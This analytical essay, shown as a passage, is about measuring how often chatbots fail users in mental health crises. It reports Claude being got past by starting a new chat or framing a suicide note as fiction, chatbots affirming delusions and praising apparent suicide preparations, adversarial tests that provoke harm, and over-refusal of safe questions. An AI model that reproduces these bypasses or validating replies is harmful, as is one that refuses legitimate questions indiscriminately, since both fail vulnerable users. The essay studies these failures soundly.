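Another approach uses the worst results in a small test to predict the worst results in a much larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) first estimates each test message's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular bad behavior. This is more informative than a single pass or fail, because a message that produces the behavior once in 1,000 attempts is a warning, even though a single attempt would usually pass.

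The researchers convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations, suggests that the highest scores often follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of messages with a score above ψ, then for high scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

This is a straight line, so the researchers can fit it to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to much rarer messages.

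For example, if the worst of 100 messages causes a failure once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 causes one once in 1,000, the line predicts a failure rate of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 and about 2% for the worst of 100,000. A company could estimate this risk before any user had sent such a message.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 samples to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is impressive for such a large extrapolation, but the true risk could still be 1 in 1,000 when the estimate is 1 in 10,000. In their main test of the worst message, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can falsely reassure a developer.

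Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Extrapolating from 1,000 test messages to a week of ChatGPT's at-risk users would require a factor of about 1,800, and extrapolating to a full year would require about 94,000. They think their extrapolation could extend that far, but they could not check it at that scale.

A fit based on ten messages also depends heavily on which ten are in the test. Most importantly, the method assumes test messages come from the same distribution as real ones. If every test message is short and the most dangerous conversations are long, the line describes the wrong conversations, even if it fits well.

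Angell and colleagues combined the last two approaches. They used importance sampling to estimate the risk of each test query with less computation, then applied extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on queries outside the test. Using less computation per query lets a company test more queries, but someone still has to decide which kinds to include.

### Failures that no tester imagined

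All these shortcuts depend on something the testers already know, such as which cases are hard, what a harmful reply looks like or which messages users send. A serious failure can fall outside that knowledge. The Ash user's private code of shapes and colors, for instance, would not have fit any group the testers had thought to create.

Suppose that one at-risk conversation in 5,000 involves a kind of delusion that no tester has considered, and the chatbot fails in half of those conversations. These failures alone produce a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 across all at-risk conversations. If a company's test scenarios don't include the delusion, running them a million times will not reveal the problem. Reweighting the results cannot help either, because a group missing from the test has no measured failure rate.

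A random sample of 30,000 real at-risk conversations would contain about six of these, with roughly a 95% chance that at least one of them would include a failure. The main advantage of this brute-force method is that nobody has to imagine the delusion in advance, an advantage the faster methods mostly lack.

The grader still has to recognize the failure. A judge model with a list of known dangers might approve a warm, fluent reply that confirms an unfamiliar delusion. A clinician might notice the problem, but reading 30,000 conversations takes far more clinician time than most tests use. A company could have clinicians read a smaller random sample without a checklist and use their findings to improve the judge. With 3,000 conversations, they would have about a 26% chance of finding at least one such failure.

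A company that samples real conversations also finds failures only after people have experienced them. If the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000, a sample of 30,000 contains about 30 conversations in which the chatbot has already failed someone.

### When the model changes

A clean test supports a claim about the version the company tested. Anthropic released at least five models between June and November 2026, and also changes the Claude.ai system prompt between versions. A company that needed six months to collect and grade its sample could finish with good evidence about a model that few people still used.

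A new version usually has a lot in common with the old one, so the old evidence keeps some value. The company can account for this by counting each old conversation as a fraction of a new one. If it counts 30,000 clean conversations with the previous model at half value, it needs another 15,000 with the new one to support the same claim. Choosing the fraction takes judgment, and a company eager to release a model has an incentive to choose a high one. Even closely related models can differ in important ways, as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 did on eating disorders.

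Running the old test conversations on the new model is a quick way to look for such changes. If the new model fails ten conversations that the old one passed, and passes only one that the old one failed, it has probably become worse at that kind of conversation. But an update could also introduce a failure that none of the old conversations would trigger.

If a company finds one failure in 30,000 conversations and retrains the model, the other 29,999 conversations took place with the old model. To count them in full as a clean record for the new one, the company would have to assume that the retraining fixed the failure and made nothing else worse.

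## Whether tests resemble real conversations

A company can grade 30,000 test conversations without finding a failure and still know little about the danger to its users. The conversations may differ from those that people in crisis have, or the grader may approve replies that a clinician would reject. To get more realistic evidence, researchers can have a language model play the person in crisis, which is quick and puts nobody at risk. They can also read what real users wrote, which is slower and raises privacy concerns.

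### How a model plays a person in crisis

To create a simulated user, researchers write a persona and give it to a language model as standing instructions. The persona might describe a man who has lost his job, sleeps badly, has thought about suicide and avoids talking about it.

*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) builds its personas from accounts by people with experience of suicide or self-harm, partner violence, or drug problems. Varying 122 details, such as past trauma and willingness to seek help, produces 14,400 possible personas. Each persona in the test reveals its risks gradually, over a conversation of up to 20 turns.

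The mental health company Spring Health developed a test called VERA-MH, which covers only suicide risk. Clinicians wrote its ten personas to cover four levels of risk and three levels of openness about it (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*).

Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, took 18 reported cases of serious harm involving chatbots and had GPT-5 vary the user's age, sex, income and circumstances. GPT-5 also wrote all the user's messages in advance, so the simulated user gets worse as scripted, however good the chatbot's replies are.

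*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) searches for the worst conversation it can produce. The model playing the client is given a kind of harm to provoke. If the chatbot responds well, the test revises the client's approach and tries again, up to five times.

| Test | Simulated users or scenarios | Model that writes the user's messages | Model that grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-Bench | 200 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
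| VERA-MH | 10 | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 3 | GPT-4o and three others |
| MHSafeEval | 58 | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini |
| Scenarios from 18 real cases | 2,160 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |

### What the simulated conversations found

K-Bench reports the most favorable results. Vowels and colleagues tested 33 models in 125 configurations, and the best scored above 95 out of 100 on handling risk. The models averaged 99.8 for recognizing and interpreting risk but only 79.9 for exploring it, which includes asking how immediate the danger is and what might protect the person. Each score averages many checklist items, so a score of 96 does not mean that the chatbot failed 4% of users.

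In K-Bench, a system prompt asking for warm emotional support raised the risk score in 24 of 61 comparisons and lowered it in 37. In Anthropic's results, by contrast, the Claude.ai prompt helped a great deal, but the K-Bench prompt did not tell models to screen for risk. More reasoning did not help on average either.

The chatbots in the VERA-MH conversations were similarly weak at asking questions. In half of the 90 conversations, the judge model marked the chatbot (GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro) as failing to establish whether the user was suicidal or currently unsafe. It marked only two for giving information about possible suicide methods, so a test that checked only for forbidden content would have passed nearly all 90.

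Archiwaranguprok and colleagues collected 157,054 message-reply pairs from four models. After they excluded the opening messages, their judge rated 53% of the replies as making harm less likely and 37% as making it more likely. The judge rated about 87% of GPT-5's replies as making harm less likely, compared with 26% for a model used for role-play. In one conversation, the user had put the household bills on automatic payment, written down passwords and left a folder of documents for a niece. Google's Gemma called this practical and brave, missing the possibility that the user might be preparing to die.

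MHSafeEval produced the most alarming numbers, drawing out harm in 91% to 99.7% of its attempts against eight models, most of them small or inexpensive. Even without the revisions, it succeeded in 53% to 87% of attempts. But a success includes any conversation that scores at least 2 on a five-point severity scale, and the judge's instructions label a 2 as "Minimal Concern." In one example at that level, a client says coworkers are deliberately excluding them from meetings, and the chatbot sympathizes and gently suggests that there may be other explanations. Lee and colleagues class this as mild gaslighting, but it could be good care for a user with paranoid delusions.

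None of these percentages measures how often chatbots fail real users. MHSafeEval keeps trying until it finds a problem, and the scenarios based on real cases all start from conversations that ended badly. Both are better suited to finding out how chatbots fail than to estimating how often they do.

### Whether the simulated users are realistic

Clinicians have checked the grading of these tests more thoroughly than the behavior of the simulated users. Vowels and colleagues compared their simulated users with the real users in 50 voice conversations with a chatbot called Amanda, and found that the two groups used similar language. However, the Amanda studies had excluded people at risk, so the comparison could cover only the simulated users with no risk. It also used fragments of about 20 words, which can sound natural even if the whole conversation develops unnaturally.

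Bentley and colleagues asked clinicians to rate the realism of VERA-MH's simulated users from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for how the users presented their problems and 3 for how they communicated. The clinicians mainly complained that the users repeated themselves, and the developers have since changed the software to reduce the repetition. In one of the 90 conversations, the model refused to play the suicidal person.

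The clinicians' ratings of how open a user was about suicidal thoughts matched the persona's instructions only 36.5% of the time, close to the roughly one-third expected by chance with three levels of openness. Developers therefore could not rely on these personas to test how a chatbot responds to people who hide suicidal thoughts.

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues based their scenarios on real cases, and a member of their team with a background in psychology checked a random subset for plausibility. No clinicians validated the grading. Two experts checked the grading of 100 MHSafeEval dialogues, but checking whether a reply is harmful does not show that a real client would have written the message before it.

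Simulated users may often be too explicit. The model playing the user has read a description of the person's suicidal thoughts, whereas a real person may not have put them into words. The model also has only 10 or 20 turns to reveal them. When the K-Bench researchers chose conversations for clinicians to rate, they left out those that gave no clear opportunity to evaluate the chatbot. This made grading easier, but it could have removed the conversations in which the danger was hardest to see.

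The VERA-MH ratings do not confirm this suspicion. When clinicians disagreed with the persona's instructions, they rated the user as more open than intended 58 times and less open 55 times. Openness seems to have been poorly controlled rather than consistently biased. But if a test contains too many explicit users, it will probably make chatbots look safer than they are. In the scenarios based on real cases, the share of helpful replies rose from 52% at the earliest stage of a crisis to 65% at the fourth, excluding neutral replies.

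Simulated users may also be too agreeable, because developers train language models to be cooperative. Stamatis and colleagues cite earlier work that found this problem even in the most advanced models. A cooperative user thanks the chatbot for the helpline number and promises to call, so the conversation ends well. A real user might reject the helpline, as Alice Carrier allegedly did, or stop replying. MHSafeEval avoids this by making its simulated clients difficult on purpose, but most distressed people are not trying to make a chatbot fail.

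### Reading 20,000 conversations with Ash

Using real conversations avoids these problems, and the audit of Ash, a mental health chatbot built by Slingshot AI, is the most detailed published attempt to do so. Ash runs on a model trained on psychotherapy data with identifying details removed. A separate classifier reads only the user's messages and can show a banner with crisis resources.

Stamatis and colleagues randomly sampled 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and another 10,000 from December. A judge model screened each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two psychologists reviewed every conversation that the judge flagged but the classifier had not, and a third settled any disagreement.

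| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed risk that the classifier missed | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Chatbot gave crisis resources anyway | 42 | 35 | 77 |
| No crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All three failures involved self-harm without a confirmed risk of suicide. In one, the user wrote an ambiguous "SH" at the end of the conversation. In another, the chatbot persuaded the user to promise to contact someone but gave no helpline number. The third user, who reported a weaker urge to self-harm afterward, had received crisis resources a week earlier.

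The December figures are lower partly because the psychologists could not keep up with the flagged conversations. In September, they received every conversation that the judge flagged in at least one of its four readings, but in December they received only those it flagged in at least three. They probably missed few failures because of this change, since the judge had flagged all three of the September failures at least three times.

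The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists found no risk in 264 of them. If those are excluded, and the classifier was right about all 456 conversations it caught, the rate is three failures in 536 at-risk conversations, or 0.56%. Among the 80 cases the classifier missed, the rate was 3.75%. A higher rate is reasonable there because one safeguard had already failed for those users.

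These figures leave out any conversation that both the judge and the classifier missed. To look for such cases, psychologists read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing how the software had labeled them. They found six involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and Ash had given crisis resources in all six.

### What six out of six can establish

By the rule of three, no failures in 600 conversations means a failure rate below 0.5% with 95% confidence. Stamatis and colleagues report this limit, and it is correct as a rate across all conversations. But it is much less reassuring than it sounds, because only 1% of the 600 conversations involved a risk. Even if Ash had never given anyone crisis resources, it would have failed in only 1% of conversations.

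For a person at risk, the relevant sample is the six at-risk conversations. The upper end of the exact 95% interval is the failure rate p at which six successes in a row would happen only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.025.

This gives a p of about 46%. The result is somewhat encouraging, but it cannot distinguish a chatbot that always gives crisis resources from one that omits them for four in every ten people at risk. To bring the upper limit down to about 1%, psychologists would need to review around 300 at-risk conversations and find no failures. If 1% of conversations are at-risk, that means reading about 30,000 random conversations.

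The larger audit makes a failure rate anywhere near 46% very unlikely, provided that the judge found most of the at-risk conversations. It flagged all six in the random sample, but a judge that finds only 54% of at-risk conversations could also have flagged all six. If the judge did find only 54%, Stamatis and colleagues estimate that the 20,000 conversations contained about 5.5 failures instead of three. Their estimate assumes that the chatbot was no more likely to fail in the at-risk conversations the judge missed than in those it found. It could easily have been more likely to fail in them, because a message that is hard for the judge to classify may also be hard for the chatbot to handle.

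The audit counts a failure only when a person at risk receives no crisis resources, so a reply with a helpline number and bad advice would pass. It does not cover psychosis, mania or eating disorders. The conversations came from people who chose a mental health app and agreed to share their data for research. They may have been more trusting or less distressed than other users. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth received some of his research funding from it. Outsiders cannot check the findings against the transcripts, which remain private to protect the users.

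### When tests of the same model disagree

Stamatis and colleagues also ran four existing tests on Ash and on six general-purpose models. The results depended heavily on the test, so someone who saw only one could misjudge how safe a model was. Every model scored close to 100% for safety on two of the tests, one made up of openly dangerous requests and the other of attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. On prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies 52% of the time and Ash 6.2%.

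Ash's 6.2% is also about 11 times the audit's rate of 0.56% for at-risk conversations. The test counted harmful content, while the audit counted missing crisis resources. The tests also used the Ash model without its classifier, banner or other safeguards, and their prompts were much more provocative than a typical conversation. Both figures could therefore be correct, but a company cannot estimate one from the other.

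A cautious model can also do well on a test without being more helpful. The fourth test measured how often models directly answer questions related to suicide, where a lower rate seems better. Ash answered 11% and GPT-5.1 answered 68%. But Ash directly answered only 5% of the safest questions, such as which state has the highest suicide rate. Asked where someone with suicidal thoughts could find the best resources online, Ash answered directly 25% of the time and GPT-5 did so 93% of the time. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot distinguish good judgment from indiscriminate avoidance.

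### How far the grades can be trusted

Judge models have improved since an early trial described in the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), in which the judge rated 88% of the chatbots' behavior as best practice, while clinicians gave that rating only 46% of the time. Even the clinicians' ratings matched one another in only 36% to 48% of cases, depending on the topic.

After the developers revised the test and trained the clinicians, the three clinicians who rated each conversation all gave the same rating 75% of the time. The judge models agreed with the clinicians' majority view about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. But the models missed 15% to 23% of the behavior that the majority rated as potentially very harmful, which is a more serious problem in a safety test than many small errors of tone.

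In K-Bench, the judge agreed with the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. Vowels and colleagues conclude that the judge is more consistent than individual clinicians. That may be true, but the comparison favors the judge, because a consensus contains fewer random errors than one person's rating. Suppose every clinician gives the right yes-or-no answer 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two clinicians will then agree about 75% of the time, while an equally accurate judge will agree with the majority of three clinicians about 81% of the time.

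Errors in grading matter more as failures become rarer. Let p be the true failure rate, s the share of failures that the judge catches, and f the share of good conversations that it wrongly marks as failures. The measured failure rate is then

m = sp + f(1 − p).

If p is 0.1%, s is 80% and f is 1%, the measured rate is about 1.08%, more than ten times the true one. A company can correct for this if it knows s and f:

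p = (m − f) / (s − f).

But the correction is very sensitive to f. If f is somewhere between 0.9% and 1.1%, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.23%. Grading more conversations with the same judge would not narrow that range. If clinicians read everything the judge flags, as in the Ash audit, they would remove most of the false alarms. Someone would still have to sample the unflagged conversations to find failures the judge missed.

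### When clinicians disagree

Failure rates based on clinical review depend on how disagreements between clinicians are counted. OpenAI's clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Suppose that two clinicians read 100 difficult replies, agree that 10 are bad and disagree about another 25. The failure rate is 10% if a failure requires both votes and 35% if one vote is enough. A larger sample would make both estimates more precise, but it would not settle which definition of failure to use.

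When clinicians in the VERA-MH study disagreed, most often one gave the best rating and the other gave the worst. This is partly because of the test's design. One serious fault is enough to give a reply the worst rating for that part of the test, so two clinicians who differ on a single question can give opposite ratings. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, so a more varied group might have disagreed more.

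Clinicians disagree more on some questions than on others. In K-Bench, they agreed on 98% of items about a chatbot's clinical judgment but only 66% of ratings of suicide risk severity. Most of the disagreements about severity were between neighboring levels, especially high and imminent. That distinction can determine whether a chatbot should suggest a helpline or urge someone to call emergency services immediately.

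Disagreement among clinicians about what counts as a failure affects small failure rates most. If clinicians agree that a chatbot gave dangerous instructions in one conversation out of 10,000, the rate for that failure can be quite precise, but a rate for "inadequate support" can't be as precise if they disagree about a quarter of the cases. Companies could publish separate rates for failures that nearly all clinicians recognize and for those they dispute, along with the rule for resolving disagreements.

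### What happened to the person afterward

None of these tests measures whether people got better or worse after a conversation. A reply can meet every criterion without helping, and an imperfect one can still help by keeping someone talking until a crisis passes. Medicine has long faced a similar problem, since a drug that seemed safe in trials may cause rare harm once millions of people take it.

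In the United States, drug companies must report serious side effects to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and doctors and patients can report them too. A cluster of reports can reveal a danger that trials were too small to detect. But many side effects go unreported, and the reports leave out people who took the drug without harm, so they can't be used to calculate how often a side effect occurs. The FDA therefore also uses insurance claims and medical records, which include people who were not harmed.

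A similar system for chatbots would need reports of suicide attempts, deaths and psychiatric emergencies that followed chatbot use. It would also need data on which version of the model the person used, how many other people at risk used it, and what happened to them. Companies hold the conversations and hospitals hold the medical records, so somebody would have to link the two, with the users' consent and strong privacy protections.

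Even linked records could mislead. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already getting worse, so its users could have more suicide attempts than other people even if it helped them. A company with two versions it considers safe enough to release could solve this by giving each to a random half of its consenting users and comparing their outcomes.

If 1% of at-risk users needed hospital treatment for self-harm within a year, and a better version of the chatbot reduced that by a tenth, a study comparing the two versions would need roughly 150,000 at-risk people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT has enough users for such a study, although far fewer might agree to link their medical records. An app with 15 at-risk users a week could not recruit enough people on its own.

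### Learning from near misses

Most bad replies don't lead to a death, so a company that learns only from deaths will learn slowly. Aviation also learns from near misses. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics report errors and close calls. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly, so they have a reason to come forward.

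Users, relatives, clinicians and company employees could report near misses involving chatbots. It would be better to send these reports to an independent body than to a company's support desk, given how OpenAI's support desk first handled Allan Brooks's complaint. To be useful, each report would need to include the conversation, the model version, the system prompt, the classifier's scores and a record of any crisis protocol that ran. Companies would have to preserve this information after an incident.

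Voluntary reports cannot produce a failure rate for chatbots or for aviation. Aviation accident rates depend on separate accident investigations and estimates of hours flown. For chatbots, the natural denominator would be the number of at-risk conversations with each version. If one version had 40 reported incidents in a million at-risk conversations and another had 60 in three million, the second would have more reported incidents but half the rate.

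Chatbot failures are harder to notice than plane crashes, which weakens the comparison with aviation. If a chatbot fails someone who then closes the app, nobody else may ever know. People would also report more failures after a well-publicized lawsuit, even if the chatbot had not changed. Regular random audits would still be necessary to find unreported failures.

### Who is missing from the evidence

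An average can hide a group for whom a chatbot works badly. K-Bench is in English only, and VERA-MH has no simulated users under 18. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that the odds of a helpful reply were about 24% lower for elderly users than for other adults, and about 29% higher for low-income users than for high-income users. But GPT-5 wrote different scenarios for each group, so these results may partly reflect how it portrays the way older or poorer people talk. The choice of model and the type of crisis mattered much more than age, sex or income.

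Measuring failure rates separately for different groups of users takes much more data. The random Ash sample had only six at-risk conversations, too few to estimate a rate for teenagers, let alone for teenagers who write in Spanish. To show a failure rate below 1% for every combination of three age groups and ten languages, a company would need about 300 at-risk conversations without a failure in each of the 30 combinations, or about 9,000 in total.

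Outside researchers need access to the evidence to check such results. Spring Health has published the VERA-MH personas, conversations and clinicians' ratings, so anyone can look for mistakes, but a developer could also train a chatbot on them. Vowels and colleagues keep their personas and grading instructions private to prevent this, so outsiders have to trust the researchers. Real conversations are harder to share because a person's account of a suicidal crisis may identify them even without their name.

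A company could let outside researchers analyze transcripts in a secure system and export only the totals. The researchers would need to draw the sample themselves, because the company could unintentionally leave out the worst conversations. Users can also donate their own transcripts, as 18 people who had experienced delusions did for the study by Moore and colleagues. Donation does not require a company's cooperation. However, people often donate conversations because they went wrong, so these transcripts can reveal a great deal about how chatbots fail but cannot be used to estimate how often they fail.

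## What failure rate could be acceptable, and who decides

Even if a company knew exactly how often its chatbot failed people at risk, someone would still have to decide whether that rate was acceptable. The decision is especially hard when the same chatbot helps many people and contributes to a few deaths.

A hypothetical chatbot has a million lonely adult users. Over a year, 200,000 of them become noticeably less lonely. The chatbot prevents 12 suicides and contributes to four deaths that would not otherwise have happened. These numbers are invented, and no real company could know them so precisely, but they make the possible standards easier to compare.

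### Better than the alternative

The imaginary chatbot is better than nothing, since eight more people would die each year without it. Comparing a chatbot with an excellent therapist makes little sense for a person who will never see a therapist. Someone in distress at three in the morning may otherwise have only a web search, or no help at all. *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, by Miers and Yeh, points out that many people without a chatbot would stay silent and wait to see whether things get worse.

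But the result depends on which alternative the company compares its chatbot with. A mediocre chatbot may be better than no help and much worse than a safer version the same company could have released. The standard is also most lenient where care is scarcest, so it gives the least protection to people who can't get help elsewhere.

It would also be very hard to check whether a chatbot reduces suicides. If 200 in a million people would die by suicide in a year without the chatbot, and 192 with it, a trial would need about 48 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

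### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 court ruling, an employer can refuse a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a cheap change in training would make the imaginary chatbot respond less enthusiastically to grand plans and sleepless nights, and would prevent three of the four deaths. The company would have to make the change, even though the chatbot already saves more people than it harms.

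This rule alone would permit a very dangerous product if nobody knew a practicable way to improve it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive therefore adds rough limits. It treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The imaginary chatbot's risk of 1 in 250,000 falls between these limits, so the company could offer the chatbot but would have to keep looking for improvements.

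Suppose 10,000 of the users have psychosis and three of the four deaths occur among them. Their risk is about 1 in 3,300, three times the upper limit. The Executive designed these limits for hazards such as factories and power stations, and they may not suit conversations. Still, any standard based only on the average risk across users would hide the higher risk to this group.

### No worse than a trained person

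Society already tolerates some mistakes by doctors and helpline staff, so demanding perfection from software may seem unreasonable. In an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA similarly suggested comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice," according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026).

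Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes such a comparison by the company Limbic. Each of 227 volunteers had one therapy-style session with a licensed therapist, a language model, or a language model inside Limbic's own safety and clinical software. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the sessions. On a standard scale of therapist competence, the models with Limbic's software averaged 4.5 and the plain models 3.2. About three-quarters of the sessions with Limbic's software scored above the cutoff for the top tenth of the therapists' sessions.

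Random assignment and blind rating make this good evidence about the quality of a single session. But the researchers did not measure whether anyone recovered, and the volunteers had not reported any risk of self-harm. The plain models, which most resemble a general-purpose chatbot, did much worse than those with Limbic's software.

A popular chatbot that matched the typical clinician could also do more damage than any one clinician, because it could make the same mistake with people all over the world at once. A therapist who mistakes mania for enthusiasm will fail some patients, and a colleague may notice.

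### Excluding the people most at risk

When a treatment is riskier for some people, doctors often tell them not to use it. If the imaginary chatbot prevents only one suicide among its users with psychosis, excluding all of them would leave 11 lives saved and one lost.

Two mental health products in an FDA pilot program take this approach. SonderMind's app is not for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder, MedTech Dive reports. Limbic's telephone service, Unpacked, excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders or eating disorders. Clinicians supervise all of Unpacked's patients, so they can check whether each patient is eligible.

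A general-purpose chatbot has to guess from what people type whether they have psychosis. If it wrongly excluded 1% of the 990,000 users without psychosis, it would turn away 9,900 people, almost as many as the group the exclusion was meant to protect. Some of the people it correctly excluded would presumably move to a chatbot with weaker safeguards.

### Zero as an aim

Many US hospitals and clinics have adopted an approach called Zero Suicide. Its supporters treat suicide among patients in care as preventable and refuse to set any target above zero. Staff screen patients, write safety plans with them, follow up after discharge and track the suicide rate.

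The approach grew partly out of a program that Henry Ford Health System in Detroit began in 2001. The suicide rate among its mental health patients fell by about three-quarters within a few years, and the system later went more than a year without a suicide. The program had no randomized comparison group and the number of deaths was small, so other changes or chance may explain part of the fall.

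A chatbot company could adopt the same aim without claiming to have eliminated failures. It would investigate all four deaths in the example, even though the chatbot had prevented 12. The company would still have to decide whether to keep offering the chatbot in the meantime. The aim could also backfire if managers punished staff for every failure, because the easiest way to avoid every dangerous reply is to refuse to talk to distressed people.

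### How good the evidence of benefit is

The 12 prevented suicides would be the hardest number in the example to establish. Miers and Yeh cite a survey of more than 1,000 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 30 people, about 3%, said it had helped them avoid suicide. If even a few of them were right, the benefit was very large. However, the respondents had chosen to use the app, the survey could not include anyone who had died, and nobody knows what the 30 would have done without Replika.

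Miers and Yeh also cite a study of people aged 12 to 21, in which 13% had used chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92% of those users found the advice helpful. This is good evidence that young people value the advice but weaker evidence that it is safe, since someone in a manic episode might rate a chatbot very highly for praising their plan to stop sleeping.

The lawsuits have the opposite bias, since people sue when something has gone terribly wrong. Causation is also difficult to prove. In Psychiatric Times' *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (2026), the psychiatrist Joe Simpson expects companies to argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of an illness that arose independently of the chatbot. Surveys of satisfied users and complaints from bereaved families therefore cannot yield a ratio of lives saved to lives lost.

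### Benefits to some and harm to others

If every user of the imaginary chatbot had the same chances of being helped or harmed, using it would be worth the risk for each of them, because it would be three times as likely to prevent their suicide as to contribute to their death. People accept similar risks when they take a medicine with rare side effects.

Among the users with psychosis, though, the chatbot causes three deaths for every one it prevents. The benefit to the 200,000 people who feel less lonely does not compensate them, and their illness may make it hard for them to judge the risk. I think a company that knows this cannot justify the harm by pointing to the average across all users. It would have to make the chatbot safer for that group, even if that made it somewhat worse for everyone else.

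Consent is an even bigger problem when the victim never used the chatbot. This may be true of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her. Her estate has also sued OpenAI. According to Legal Newsline, a federal judge allowed the suit over Soelberg's suicide to continue alongside hers, distinguishing whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused her death from whether it caused his suicide. No court has decided either question.

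A product can be acceptable even if it harms bystanders. Most countries allow cars even though cars kill pedestrians, but they require licenses, working brakes and insurance, and elected governments set those rules. A chatbot company acting alone has much less authority to decide how much danger strangers should face.

The example is easier to judge because the chatbot prevents more deaths than it causes. If it prevented no suicides, someone would have to weigh four deaths against 200,000 people's relief from loneliness. Refusing all such trades would rule out most cars, but accepting them without limit would allow any number of deaths if enough people enjoyed the product.

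### When the user is a minor

Children cannot consent to serious risks as adults can, so their parents and the state have a stronger claim to decide. Common Sense Media advises teenagers not to use Claude for mental health advice or emotional support. Claude kept offering crisis resources within a conversation. But testers who had shown signs of suicidal thoughts could open a new chat and get detailed information about harmful substances that Claude had just refused to give. It also wrote a realistic suicide note when a tester said it was for a story.

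Those tests used models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has since released several others. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, but users report their own age. Common Sense Media thought Claude should have refused to continue once it had strong evidence that the user was a teenager. Refusing would enforce the age limit, but a teenager in crisis might feel abandoned.

Character.AI went further in November 2025 and banned minors from open-ended chat. The ban does not depend on detecting distress, though the company still has to detect age. It also removes the benefits of those chats. That month, an advisory committee told the FDA that digital therapy might give young people ways to cope when stigma or their parents' resistance kept them from seeing a therapist. According to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), the members wanted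 large, well-controlled trials and products designed for each age group.

Some families want companies to keep children away from chatbots altogether. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, died by suicide after using ChatGPT. His family's complaint, filed in October 2026, alleges that the chatbot drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom. His father, Charbel Habib, accepts that AI will help cure cancer, but says "None of that happens in a chat with a fifteen-year-old," as quoted by Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family.

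Eight states had sued OpenAI two days earlier. The company responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that "no system can be perfect," according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In August, it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards and parental controls.

Charbel Habib's argument is strongest against long, intimate conversations and weaker against help with algebra. It also shifts the burden of proof when the users are children. A regulator might allow a chatbot for adults until there is good evidence that it does more harm than good, but could reasonably require good evidence of benefit before allowing one for children. The surveys that Miers and Yeh cite do not provide that evidence.

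### Whether more liability would help

Miers, a law professor at the University of Akron, and Yeh, a law student there, argue that more liability would make chatbots worse for distressed users. Companies cannot prevent every suicide, so they would treat any conversation about distress as a legal risk. Their chatbots would refer users to the 988 crisis line even when nobody had mentioned suicide, or end conversations abruptly. The companies would also invest less in detecting suicidal thoughts. Miers and Yeh want lawmakers to fund better systems and consider shielding companies from some lawsuits.

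A serious problem with detection is that a company that checks messages for signs of danger creates records that can be used against it in court, a risk it could avoid by never checking. Adam Raine's parents, for example, used the flags that OpenAI's software allegedly raised on his messages as part of their case.

Facing lawsuits and political pressure, Character.AI removed open-ended chat for minors, much as Miers and Yeh would predict. But after the Raines sued, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to respond more supportively rather than simply making it refuse. This shows that a company facing liability can do something other than restrict its service, though the timing does not prove that the suit caused the improvement.

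Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who leads the Psychiatric Times discussion, expects neither regulation of AI companies nor self-restraint by them, and sees lawsuits as the only hope of making them more responsible. Families' lawyers argue similarly. Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law accuses OpenAI of treating the public "like guinea pigs."

Complete legal protection would leave families unable to challenge a company that ignored a cheap and obvious fix. Narrower protection could cover only companies that measured their failures, published the rates and let outsiders audit them. Companies would then be penalized less for looking for failures, but could still be penalized for doing nothing.

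### What a court would ask

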